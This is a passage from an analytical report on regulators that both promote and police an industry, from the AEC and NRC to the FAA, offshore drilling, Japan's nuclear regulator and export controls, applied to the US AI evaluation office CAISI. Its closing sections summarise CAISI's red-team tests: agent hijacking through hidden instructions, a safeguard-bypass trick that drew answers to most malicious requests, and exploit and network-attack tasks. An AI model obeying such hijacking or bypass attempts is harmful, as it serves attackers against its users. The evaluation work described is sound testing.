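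A reactor's size mattered because its fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the core can melt. The AEC had relied on the containment building to hold the radiation, but in October 1967 a task force led by William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported that a molten core might break through it. From then on, public safety depended mainly on the emergency cooling system, which floods the core with water after a leak.

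No one had tested such a system properly. The AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho since the early 1960s, but poor management, design changes and lack of money kept delaying it. The advisers and the regulatory staff complained, but the AEC moved money from safety research on existing reactor types to the fast breeder, which Seaborg called "a priority national goal". The regulators could only ask for experiments, because the people developing new reactors controlled the budget.

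In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests. They heated a nine-inch imitation core with electricity, let the water escape and pumped in emergency water. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The tests showed that engineers could not trust the methods they had been using to predict what would happen. They did not show that real systems would fail, because a real core was 144 inches long and its pipes were arranged differently. Between 1963 and 1969, the AEC had already issued 38 construction permits for plants of more than 515 megawatts, most of them between 800 and 1,100.

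The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the Joint Committee, at a time when utilities were complaining about slow licensing and Seaborg was persuading President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. In June 1971, before its task force had finished studying the problem, the AEC issued interim rules that it said would make emergency cooling adequate. News of the tests came out anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists called for a halt to licensing, and the AEC agreed to hold public hearings.

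The hearings began in early 1972 and took up 135 days over a year and a half. Critics could question the AEC's experts, and the experts disagreed with each other. Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, two of the agency's own regulatory engineers, had advised before the interim rules came out that nobody could predict the cooling systems' performance well enough to license plants on that basis. Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge testified that a number of colleagues there shared such doubts. The final rule, issued in December 1973, made modest changes, such as lowering the maximum temperature allowed for the metal casing around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

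Promotion clearly affected how the AEC spent its research money and what it told the public, but whether it made the plants less safe is less clear. The Idaho test reactor did not begin its nuclear experiments until 1978, and they showed that emergency cooling worked better than the licensing calculations had assumed. The optimists on the staff were largely right, though they had no experimental evidence in 1971.

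The AEC could also be strict. In the same month as the interim rules, it proposed cutting the permitted radioactive releases from normally operating plants by a factor of about 100, and the industry protested. Tightening these limits was probably easier than dealing with the cooling problem. In 1968 most plants had released less than 3% of what the old limits allowed, so they could meet much tighter ones at fairly low cost.

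### Calvert Cliffs

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect on 1 January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC took eleven months to propose rules for complying. Under those rules, its hearing boards would consider environmental questions only if a participant raised them, and not until March 1971. The agency would rely on other agencies' environmental standards instead of making its own assessment.

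Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, took the AEC to court. On 23 July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the AEC's reading of the National Environmental Policy Act "makes a mockery of the Act". The court required the AEC to weigh environmental costs against benefits itself, whether or not anyone objected, and to do so even for plants already being built.

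The rules in this case were public, so nobody had hidden anything. Walker and Wellock attribute them to an overwhelmed regulatory staff, officials' sincere belief that nuclear plants were cleaner than coal and, above all, the AEC's fear of delays in licensing. An overworked agency with no promotional duty might have written similar rules for the first two reasons alone.

An earlier dispute is better evidence of what promotion contributed. Nuclear plants discharge warm water, which can kill fish. The AEC said it had no legal power to regulate this, and the courts agreed. But when members of Congress proposed bills to give it that power, the AEC opposed them unless coal plants had to meet the same conditions, because it did not want to put nuclear power at a competitive disadvantage. A safety regulator has no obvious reason to care about nuclear power's market share, so the promotional duty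 probably helped shape the AEC's environmental rules, though less clearly than it shaped the Fermi permit.

### Schlesinger and the breakup

James Schlesinger, an economist from the White House budget office, became chairman in August 1971 and decided not to appeal the Calvert Cliffs ruling. In October he told industry executives in Florida not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". He said promoting and protecting the industry had been justified when it was young, but the agency should now act mainly as a referee.

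The 1954 Act had not changed, so a determined chairman could evidently interpret the same dual mandate very differently from Strauss or Seaborg. That counts against blaming everything on the statute. But Schlesinger's successors were free to interpret it differently again, and he could not quickly undo the distrust the AEC had earned. The cooling hearings produced bad headlines for months. In 1972 the agency also had to abandon its plan to bury nuclear waste in a Kansas salt mine. It had announced the plan before studying the geology thoroughly, and state scientists had correctly warned that the site was unsuitable.

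Critics had wanted to split the AEC for years, and the energy crisis widened support for the idea. Nixon proposed separate agencies for energy research and nuclear licensing in June 1973, and the Arab oil embargo that October made the matter urgent. According to Walker and Wellock, Nixon wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and presumably do it faster. Both utilities frustrated by licensing delays and critics who thought permits were too easy to get could support that.

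The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave the AEC's licensing and safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The AEC's laboratories, weapons work and breeder reactor program went to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, which also took over federal research on coal, solar and geothermal energy. In the Act's opening section, Congress declared that the country needed to develop all its energy sources and that separating regulation from the AEC's other work was in the public interest. The breakup therefore served energy development as well as safety, since it created a stronger developer that no longer had to answer for licensing disputes.

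### The first years of the NRC

The NRC opened in January 1975 with most of the AEC's regulatory staff and nearly all of its rules. *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger 2026) found that four of the first five commissioners had worked at or with the AEC. The Joint Committee, which had long pressed for more reactors, lasted until 1977.

The people who made the final safety decisions at the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission no longer had a reactor programme of their own to protect. They also had a research office, so they did not have to ask the developers to pay for experiments. Walker and Wellock judge that development needs were less likely to override the new agency's safety decisions.

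On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling came on as designed, but the instruments confused the operators, who reduced the flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment building held and very little radiation escaped. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer nearby attributable to the accident.

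A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. They realised their mistake in time. The NRC knew about the incident but had not made sure that operators elsewhere learned from it.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), found signs that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced how the NRC regulated. Kemeny's commission thought the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety and was too absorbed in licensing new plants to watch the ones already running. It recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the five commissioners but gave their chairman more power.

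This finding suggests that removing a regulator's duty to promote an industry does not end its promotional habits, at least not within four years. One explanation is that the AEC's staff brought their attitudes with them, in which case time and new recruits would help. Another is that any regulator that deals with one industry every day comes to see things partly as that industry does. The FDA never had a duty to promote drug companies, so its closeness to Biogen over Aduhelm fits the second explanation better. The Kemeny report does not settle which mattered more.

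The accident directly prompted the NRC to impose stricter training and testing on operators, set up an office to study incidents at working plants, and station at least two inspectors at each site. It also led the NRC to stop issuing operating licences until February 1980. An agency that also had to promote nuclear power would probably have found that pause harder to order, though nobody can test this. The separation has since weakened in spirit, as laws and orders of the past few years have pushed the NRC towards enabling new reactors.

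### How far the comparison with AI goes

The two cases are most alike in the reasons for promotion. In 1954 the government wanted civilian reactors largely for prestige and a lead over a rival power, and in 2026 it talks about AI in the same way. A race gives officials a reason to treat any delay as harmful to the country, which is how Vance justified the Fermi permit.

In 1956 the AEC gave its advisers' warning to the company but refused to give it to Michigan's governor. Similarly, in August 2026 the White House went over its testing framework with the leading AI developers and kept it from everyone else. When an applicant knows more than the public about the government's doubts, outsiders can't tell whether the government addressed them.

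Douglas's point about momentum may apply more strongly to AI. A utility had to ask permission before it started building, but an AI developer has usually paid to train a model before government testers see it, so any request to hold the model back comes after the investment.

The AEC was unusual in other ways. In 1969 it had about 7,200 employees, and its contractors had about 125,000 (Walker 1992, *Containing the Atom*). It made nuclear weapons, owned the laboratories that designed reactors, and for years owned all the reactor fuel. When its regulators evaluated a breeder reactor, they were judging a technology that their colleagues had developed and their chairman had praised to Congress. By contrast, private companies built today's frontier models, and CAISI is a tiny office. American officials may want the companies to succeed, but they have less of their own work to defend.

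The AEC's power over experts would also be hard to repeat. Price could scare off the unions' witnesses because almost everyone who knew about reactors worked for the agency. Many AI researchers have never worked for the government. More of them depend on the developers, which creates a different problem for anyone seeking independent witnesses.

Utilities in the 1950s were nervous about nuclear power, and the AEC had to attract them with free research, subsidies and insurance. It worried that strict rules would leave it with no reactors to regulate. AI companies are investing enormous sums without such encouragement, so an AI regulator has less reason to fear that a demanding test will kill the industry. It may fear instead that China will get ahead. That could make it more lenient, but it could also make it stricter, as the June ban on foreign users showed.

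The dangers are different too. A reactor's main danger to the public is an accident, and because it stays in one place, inspectors can visit it and order it to shut down. A model can do harm because somebody misuses it, and no agency can recall an open-weight one. Reactors also take years to build, so the AEC could give one a provisional permit in 1956 and expect to have several years to resolve its doubts, while the 2026 order gives the government up to 30 days.

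Finally, the AEC's history offers little guidance on choosing a model's first users. The AEC decided who could build reactors, hold nuclear materials and read classified research, but any qualified utility could apply for a reactor licence, and granting one did not leave fewer for others, so the AEC never had to pick 20 organisations out of 200. The episodes are good evidence of how promotion can affect safety findings and their publication, but much weaker evidence of how it would affect a list of trusted partners.

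## Evidence from other agencies with competing mandates

The AEC built bombs and competed with a rival superpower, so its history alone can't show what a dual mandate usually does. But economists have a theory about people with two jobs, and several other agencies have helped an industry while regulating it.

### Ten units of effort

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the theory in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). An employer can reward only the results it can measure. If a worker has two tasks and only one is easy to measure, a bonus for that task draws effort away from the other. A school that pays teachers by test scores will get more test practice and less teaching of what the tests leave out.

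Suppose an agency divides 10 units of effort between promotion and safety, and each task yields the square root of the effort it receives, so each added unit achieves less than the one before. If Congress rewards both tasks equally, the agency does best by giving each 5 units, and each yields about 2.2.

Now suppose Congress rewards promotion three times as much as safety. If the agency puts *a* units of effort into promotion, its total reward is 3√*a* + √(10 − *a*). At the best split, moving a little effort either way gains nothing, so 3/√*a* = 1/√(10 − *a*), which gives 9 units for promotion and 1 for safety. The yield from promotion rises by about a third, to 3, and the yield from safety falls by more than half, to 1, even though nobody in the agency is corrupt or indifferent to safety.

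In that example the two tasks compete only for time. They can also interfere with each other, as when a safety order delays a product. If each unit of safety yield reduces promotion yield by a third of a unit, the agency gains 1 and loses 3 × ⅓ = 1, so it does no safety work. But if safety increases promotion yield by the same amount, perhaps because people fly more when they trust aeroplanes, the best split is about 7 for promotion and 3 for safety.

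Dividing the agency in two, with 5 units each, restores the even split whatever the rewards. But Congress also sets the budgets, and if it cares three times as much about promotion, it can give the promotion agency 9 units and the safety agency 1. Congress would at least have to vote for the small safety budget in public, whereas a merged agency can move effort from safety to promotion without many outsiders noticing.

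Biber, a law professor at Berkeley, applies the theory to American agencies in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009). Biber expects an agency to neglect a secondary goal that interferes with its main one and is hard for outsiders to measure. This can happen even if the agency sincerely shares Congress's aims and hasn't been captured, meaning it hasn't come to serve the companies it regulates. Biber's main example is the Forest Service, which some observers accuse of putting timber ahead of its other duties, such as protecting wildlife.

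The theory fits government loosely. Civil service rules make it hard to dismiss or demote officials for neglecting a task, and Congress has to spend time on hearings to put pressure on an agency. Biber also warns that splitting an agency is often impractical when its tasks are closely connected. An alternative is to let a second agency comment on the first one's decisions, or even block them. The Fish and Wildlife Service does something like this when it reviews other agencies' projects for their effects on endangered species.

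### A comparison of 144 agencies

The best statistical evidence comes from *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012), a Harvard doctoral thesis on regulators with several missions. It uses grades that the White House budget office gave to nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. One part of each grade measured, from 0 to 100, how far the programme had met its goals. Carrigan matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and averaged each agency's scores, weighted by programme funding.

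The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work had the lowest average score, 47.9, compared with 63.3 for the 11 agencies that only regulated and 56.2 for the 95 that did no regulating. After adjusting for funding and political leaning, Carrigan found that combining regulation with other work was associated with a score 9.5 points lower. The gap was the same size when he compared agencies within the same department. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the first estimate runs from about 2 to 17 points.

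The agencies' regulatory programmes and their other programmes scored almost the same, 49.0 and 48.2, which fits the effort model badly. If the agencies had sacrificed regulation to their other work, the regulatory programmes should have scored lower. Part of Carrigan's explanation is that staff with several missions are less sure what they are supposed to achieve. In government surveys, 29% of employees at the combined agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, only slightly below the 32% elsewhere. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), a later article by Carrigan, puts more weight on agencies having to take conflicting stances towards the same people, such as helping a company one day and fining it the next.

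The grades have serious limits as a measure of safety. According to a review published by the Cato Institute, a heavy-handed regulator could score well by efficiently destroying an industry. An agency could also help its industry by setting itself easy safety goals and then score well by meeting them, so the grades might not reveal the failure that critics of dual mandates worry about. The graders worked for President George W. Bush, and agencies with more conservative reputations got better grades. The difference in reputation between the Labor Department and the Interior Department was worth about 11 points, more than the effect of combining missions. The second mission was often something other than promotion, such as making grants or running a service.

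### Four agencies and their reforms

Case studies can show what the grades leave out. In each of these four, one authority was responsible for both controlling and encouraging an activity until a failure led politicians to change the arrangement.

| Authority | Duties | Failure | Reform | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Encourage aviation and regulate its safety | ValuJet crash, 1996 (110 deaths) | Congress cut back the promotional duty in 1996 | Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 (346 deaths) |
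| Minerals Management Service (MMS) | Lease the seabed to oil companies, collect royalties and regulate drilling | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 (11 deaths and 4.9 million barrels of oil spilled) | The Interior Department divided it into three in 2010–11 | The department rejoined leasing and safety in July 2026 |
| Japan's industry ministry | Promote nuclear power and house its regulator | Fukushima meltdowns, 2011 | Parliament created a separate regulator in 2012 | Much stricter licensing and slow restarts |
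| US Commerce Department | Promote exports and stop dangerous ones | Soviet acquisition of Western technology | A separate control bureau opened inside the department in 1987 | Licences for Iraq until 1990; one secretary still has both duties |

### Aviation

In 1958 Congress told the new aviation agency to encourage civil aviation as well as keep it safe. On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire in its cargo hold and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing everyone on board. The cargo included oxygen generators that a maintenance contractor had packed without safety caps.

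ValuJet was a low-cost airline that had grown very fast. In February, FAA analysts suggested that the agency consider recertifying it from scratch. The FAA inspected the airline more closely but let it keep flying. After a ValuJet plane crashed, the transportation secretary, Federico Peña, publicly said the airline was safe. The FAA grounded it five weeks after the crash, and Peña then asked Congress to remove the FAA's duty to promote aviation.

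In 1996 Congress made safety the FAA's highest priority but did not fully remove the agency's duty to promote aviation. The law that Biber quotes from 2000 still required the administrator to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics". The legislators who negotiated the final text said they wanted to address public perceptions of a conflict, not to require changes in how the agency worked. The 1996 reform is therefore a poor test of what happens when a regulator stops promoting its industry.

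The two 737 MAX airliners crashed after a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA engineers did not know the full extent of the change. The FAA also let Boeing leave the software out of the pilots' manual.

The FAA had handed much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who acted on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid them. Congress had encouraged this for years, because the FAA had too few engineers to check everything and manufacturers complained of delays. A law that President Trump signed 24 days before the first crash pushed the agency to delegate more. After that crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency let the planes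 keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020, after the second crash.

Delegation explains more here than the wording of the FAA's mandate. The mandate may have encouraged delegation, since officials who see the manufacturer's schedule as partly their own concern will find delegation easier to accept. But an agency responsible only for safety, with the same shortage of engineers, would have been nearly as tempted to delegate.

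The FAA's wider record is another reason not to blame the mandate for too much. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no large American airline had an accident that killed more than one person. Airlines lose customers when aeroplanes crash, so safety and promotion often support each other in aviation, as in the version of the model where the agency splits its effort about 7 to 3.

### Offshore oil

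James Watt, then the interior secretary, created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 because an earlier division of the offshore programme had gone badly. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* describes how the Geological Survey and the Bureau of Land Management had shared the work. An independent commission found that poor royalty collection was costing the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and a House committee complained of "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". The MMS leased the seabed, regulated drilling and collected the revenue.

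On 20 April 2010, BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports that President Obama's commission of inquiry concluded the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation. The commission also found other causes, the immediate ones being mistakes by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean, according to Rusch's summary of its report. ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium, reports that the commission also found the agency's funding had stayed flat through two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling.

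Carrigan thinks politicians and the public were much more to blame than the agency's structure. The royalty collectors worked in Colorado and the drilling regulators near the Gulf, under different managers, and the two groups had so little contact that they struggled to share data. Even so, after the spill many people took the royalty staff's misconduct as a sign of how the agency regulated drilling. Investigators had found royalty staff accepting gifts from oil companies and having sexual relationships with industry contacts.

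Congress had mostly stopped asking about offshore safety. MMS staff testified at 22 hearings that dealt substantially with offshore regulation from 1982 to 1995, but at only one from 1996 to 2009, and that one was mainly about drilling on land. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on some deepwater leases, and in 2006 it gave the agency a year to offer 8.3 million acres of the Gulf for lease. Polls showed growing public support for offshore drilling. Less than three weeks before the explosion, Obama said modern rigs "generally don't cause spills". Carrigan doubts that a regulator with no other mission would have acted very differently, because it would have had to defy the law, both elected branches and public opinion.

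This argument is strong on royalties but weaker on leasing. The MMS put its leasing and safety staff in one closely connected division, and Carrigan accepts that this created the conditions for conflict. The hearings also fit the effort model, in which Congress sets the rewards. They help to explain why promotion was rewarded more than safety, but having both tasks in one division made it easier for staff to shift their effort toward promotion. The evidence can't show how much effort would have shifted through the budget even if the tasks had been in separate divisions.

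Carrigan also considers the breakup of the MMS largely symbolic. In 2012 congressional auditors found that the new leasing and safety bureaus still shared a New Orleans office and a computer system, and officials had listed 49 ways in which the bureaus' work was interdependent. Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years, told Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, that the split had brought one real gain. A safety official now attended the department's regular leadership meetings, whereas safety had previously come up largely after an incident.

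On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order ending that separation by merging the leasing and safety bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* blames the 2010 disaster mainly on the companies, and says the merger will save money and advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. Royalty collection stays separate to avoid conflicts of interest, but if Carrigan is right about the MMS, that separation mattered least and the one between leasing and safety mattered most.

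Staffing may matter more than either. Northey and Stevenson report that the two bureaus had 1,500 full-time employees under President Biden and about 1,000 by April 2026, and that the Trump administration wanted to reduce this to 874 and cut funding by 42%. A 2025 law requires many more lease sales. The top offshore safety regulator in Alaska warned in a public comment that staffing there was too low even for existing leases, and the administration later put the regulator on leave. Most of the job losses came before the merger, so keeping the bureaus separate had not protected their staffing.

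In August, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (Patteson, 2026) reported that Matt Giacona, the new agency's acting director, was leaving for Halliburton, one of the companies that Obama's commission had blamed. Officials can leave any regulator for the industry it oversees, whether or not the regulator also has a duty to promote that industry. Democrats in Congress have asked the government's auditors to examine the merger, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office. It is too early to tell whether the merger has made drilling less safe.

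### Japan's nuclear regulator

Japan is the strongest of the four cases against combining the two duties. From 2001, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency regulated reactors as part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Staff could move between regulating reactors and promoting them during their careers.

The ministry's regulators had already shown how competing mandates could affect their work. In 2000 an engineer who had inspected reactors for General Electric told them that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had concealed damage at its plants. Officials gave the engineer's name to TEPCO, and the public did not learn of the falsified records for two years.

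In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at its Fukushima Daiichi plant, but it had prepared the plant for a wave of only about 6 metres. TEPCO doubted the calculation and asked for more research instead of building higher defences. It reported the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami of about that height flooded the plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down. The regulator had known for years that the tsunami risk needed to be reassessed, but it had not made TEPCO hurry.

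In 2012, a commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the Fukushima nuclear accident man-made and concluded that the industry had captured its regulators. TEPCO, the plant's operator, knew far more about its reactors than the regulators, who often relied on the industry's account of what was safe.

Japan also had a second safety body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, outside the industry ministry. It advised the government and had no duty to promote nuclear power. In the early 1990s, one of its working groups considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of electrical power. The group asked the utilities to help write the reasons for keeping the existing rules, which it then kept. A long loss of power later destroyed the reactors at Fukushima. So taking the duty to promote nuclear power away from the regulator would probably not have been enough, though the commission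 had less power and fewer staff than a full regulator.

Japan thoroughly reformed its nuclear regulation after the Fukushima accident. According to Carrigan, the government's first plan, in August 2011, was to create a new safety agency under the Environment Ministry. Parliament went further and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012 as an independent commission attached to that ministry. Every reactor had to meet new standards before restarting. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2025. In November 2024 the authority refused a restart for the first time under the new standards, because it could not rule out an active fault under a reactor at Tsuruga.

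Independence probably helped the authority to refuse. But the accident also changed public opinion and made courts and local governors more willing to stop reactors. A regulator still inside the industry ministry would have become stricter too, so nobody can neatly separate the effect of independence from the effect of the accident.

### Export controls

The Commerce Department's case is the closest to deciding who may use an AI model, because an export licence determines who may have a technology. In the early 1980s the department's International Trade Administration both helped American companies sell abroad and ruled on export licences for sensitive goods. The Soviet Union was buying and stealing Western computers and machine tools for its armed forces. Senate investigators led by Sam Nunn reported in 1982 that the department had too little staff, training and equipment for enforcement,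 and recommended transferring that work to the Customs Service.

Senator Jake Garn wanted to move export controls from the Commerce Department to a new Office of Strategic Trade. Congress instead passed a milder law in 1985 that required a separate under secretary for export administration. In 1987 the department opened a new control bureau, now called the Bureau of Industry and Security, while export promotion stayed with the International Trade Administration. Both agencies report to the commerce secretary, so the two functions were put in separate offices but not structurally separated.

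Between 1985 and 1990 the department approved 771 licences for sales to Iraq, worth about $1.5 billion, and it went on approving them after the new bureau opened. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, Congress asked for the records, and officials altered some of them before handing them over. The department's inspector general found that they had changed descriptions of trucks designed for military use to make the trucks look civilian.

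The control bureau had no sales targets, so they don't explain this well. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush wanted good relations with Iraq, at first as a counterweight to Iran. Dennis Kloske, who ran the bureau, told Congress in 1991 that he had recommended tighter controls the year before and that the State Department had resisted. If his account is right, the separated office produced an official who wanted to refuse more sales, but the administration's foreign policy prevailed.

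Since 1995 an executive order has let the State, Defense and Energy Departments review export licence applications. If they disagree with Commerce, they can take the dispute to higher committees and finally to the president. This resembles Biber's idea of having one agency check another, and it gives security officials a say without moving the licensing staff out of Commerce. It could work for access to frontier models if the departments could settle disputes within days.

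The 1987 arrangement doesn't restrain a president who wants a sale to go through. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license Nvidia's H20 chip for China in return for 15% of the revenue, which gave the government a financial interest in approving sales. Yet the Commerce Department can also be very strict. In June 2026 it barred all foreigners from two Anthropic models. The bills that would put an AI regulator in the department would repeat the 1987 arrangement.

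### How much to blame on the dual mandate

People usually study an agency's structure after the agency has failed, which may make dual mandates look worse than they are. Of the 49 agencies in Carrigan's data that did any regulating, 38 also had a mission other than regulating. Four agencies picked at random from the 49 would all have a second mission about 35% of the time. A list of four failed regulators with second missions would therefore be unremarkable even if second missions did no harm.

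Regulators with only one mission fail too. On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, which regulated the mine, had no duty to promote mining. Congress had moved mine safety enforcement from the Interior Department to the Labor Department in 1977, partly because Interior also promoted mineral production. An independent panel found in 2012 that timely enforcement of the law would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it. The agency had lost many experienced inspectors and was short of trained replacements.

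The dispute is about what would have happened if these agencies had lost their duty to promote their industries and nothing else had changed. Boeing's employees would still have done much of the FAA's work, Congress would still have wanted more oil from the Gulf, and TEPCO would still have known more than its regulators. The public record of these cases contains little evidence of the dual mandate's influence as direct as the AEC commissioner's 1956 defence of the Fermi permit, which cited the possible delay to the programme. Weak budgets, delegation, capture and political pressure together probably explain more of the four failures than the dual mandate does.

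The mandate still matters, because it changes how those pressures work. A president who wants more drilling can ask a combined agency to meet its leasing targets, which is part of its job, and the agency can quietly move staff away from inspections. To get the same result from a separate safety regulator, the president would have to cut its budget, replace its head or overrule it, and Congress and the press are more likely to notice. That protection is useful, but it depends on someone outside objecting, and it doesn't help a regulator with too few experts. An office as small as CAISI would have to rely heavily on the developers' own knowledge of their models even if its only duty were safety.

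## Whether promotion and control of access distort AI evaluations

A duty to promote American AI, or a say over who may use it, could distort the government's evaluations even if nobody falsifies a score. Officials could choose convenient models to test, set the danger threshold where it suits them, or publish only results they like. Developers could also hold things back from testers who might restrict their sales. The public evidence is lopsided, because CAISI has published a lot about Chinese models and very little about American ones.

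### The 2025 change of mission

In June 2025, Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it new subjects to evaluate. The Commerce Department said CAISI would assess the adoption of foreign AI systems and "the state of international AI competition", and would look for back doors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' models. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and NIST still listed "U.S. dominance" of international standards among the center's aims.

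People disagreed about how much the US AI Safety Institute changed when it was renamed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, described a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the core mission was the same. Each is partly right, because the staff kept testing American models but the public stopped hearing much about it.

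In late 2024 the old institute and its British counterpart published their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since the name change, the assessments of particular models that NIST has listed have covered Chinese companies' models, using American models for comparison. The public has mostly learned of CAISI's findings about American models from the developers. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, both of which OpenAI had already fixed.

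In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and, "as appropriate", publish the results. So promotion has affected which models the public can read about, but this doesn't show that it affected the scores.

### DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the September 2025 report, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more hacking and programming tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey the attacker as those built on leading American models. When CAISI used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek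 model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was much more careful. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* reports that CAISI called the results preliminary, acknowledged limitations in its methods and declined to say that any model was superior.

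Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the report a "hit piece" and objected that it contained no evidence of malicious code, back doors or stolen data. This objection is a fair answer to Lutnick's press statement, but it does little to undermine the measurements, because a model without a back door can still follow a hijacker's instructions.

CAISI's later assessments are more mixed. It tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 (CAISI, 2026). *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) covers a model from another Chinese company. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) helped CAISI assess Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

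| Model and date of report | A result against it | A result in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Solved 40% of one set of hacking tasks; GPT-5 solved 73.5% | Scored 93.1% on a mathematics test; GPT-5 scored 91.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind the best American models | Cheaper than the closest American match on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Never refused to help build exploits in 10 test tasks | Resisted all the published hijacking attacks that CAISI tried |
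| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Got to step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average; the best American models got to 28.5 | Beat GLM-5.2, and finished the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts |

An office that was simply advertising American AI would have left out most of the right-hand column. But evaluators can also slant a result through their choice of tests. CAISI gets its "eight months" from a statistical model used for school exams, in which the chance that an AI model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales ability so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high.

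CAISI gives equal weight to five subjects: hacking, programming, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but scored 44% to Opus's 60% on a programming test that CAISI built. More weight on mathematics would have narrowed the gap. CAISI says it committed to the whole set of benchmarks beforehand and didn't select any based on results. Equal weights are also the obvious choice. CAISI keeps the programming test private so that developers can't train on it, but this also prevents outsiders from inspecting it.

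The GLM-5.2 report makes the American models look slightly better than they are in one respect. CAISI measured their hacking ability with the companies' outer safeguards switched off, and their refusals with those safeguards on. Each setting suits what it was used to measure, but a reader who puts the charts together gets an American model with the hacking ability of the unguarded version and the refusals of the guarded one, a combination ordinary customers can't buy.

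British results are the best available check on CAISI's. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, a gap of four months, and CAISI also matched it with Opus 4.6. On a simulated company network, the British gap was nearly seven months, so CAISI's figure was more favorable to GLM-5.2. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the British found a gap of five months on short tasks, compared with CAISI's eight, but CAISI's figure covers all five subjects, so the two don't measure the same thing. Nothing here suggests that CAISI marked the Chinese models down.

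### Choosing the benchmark and the threshold

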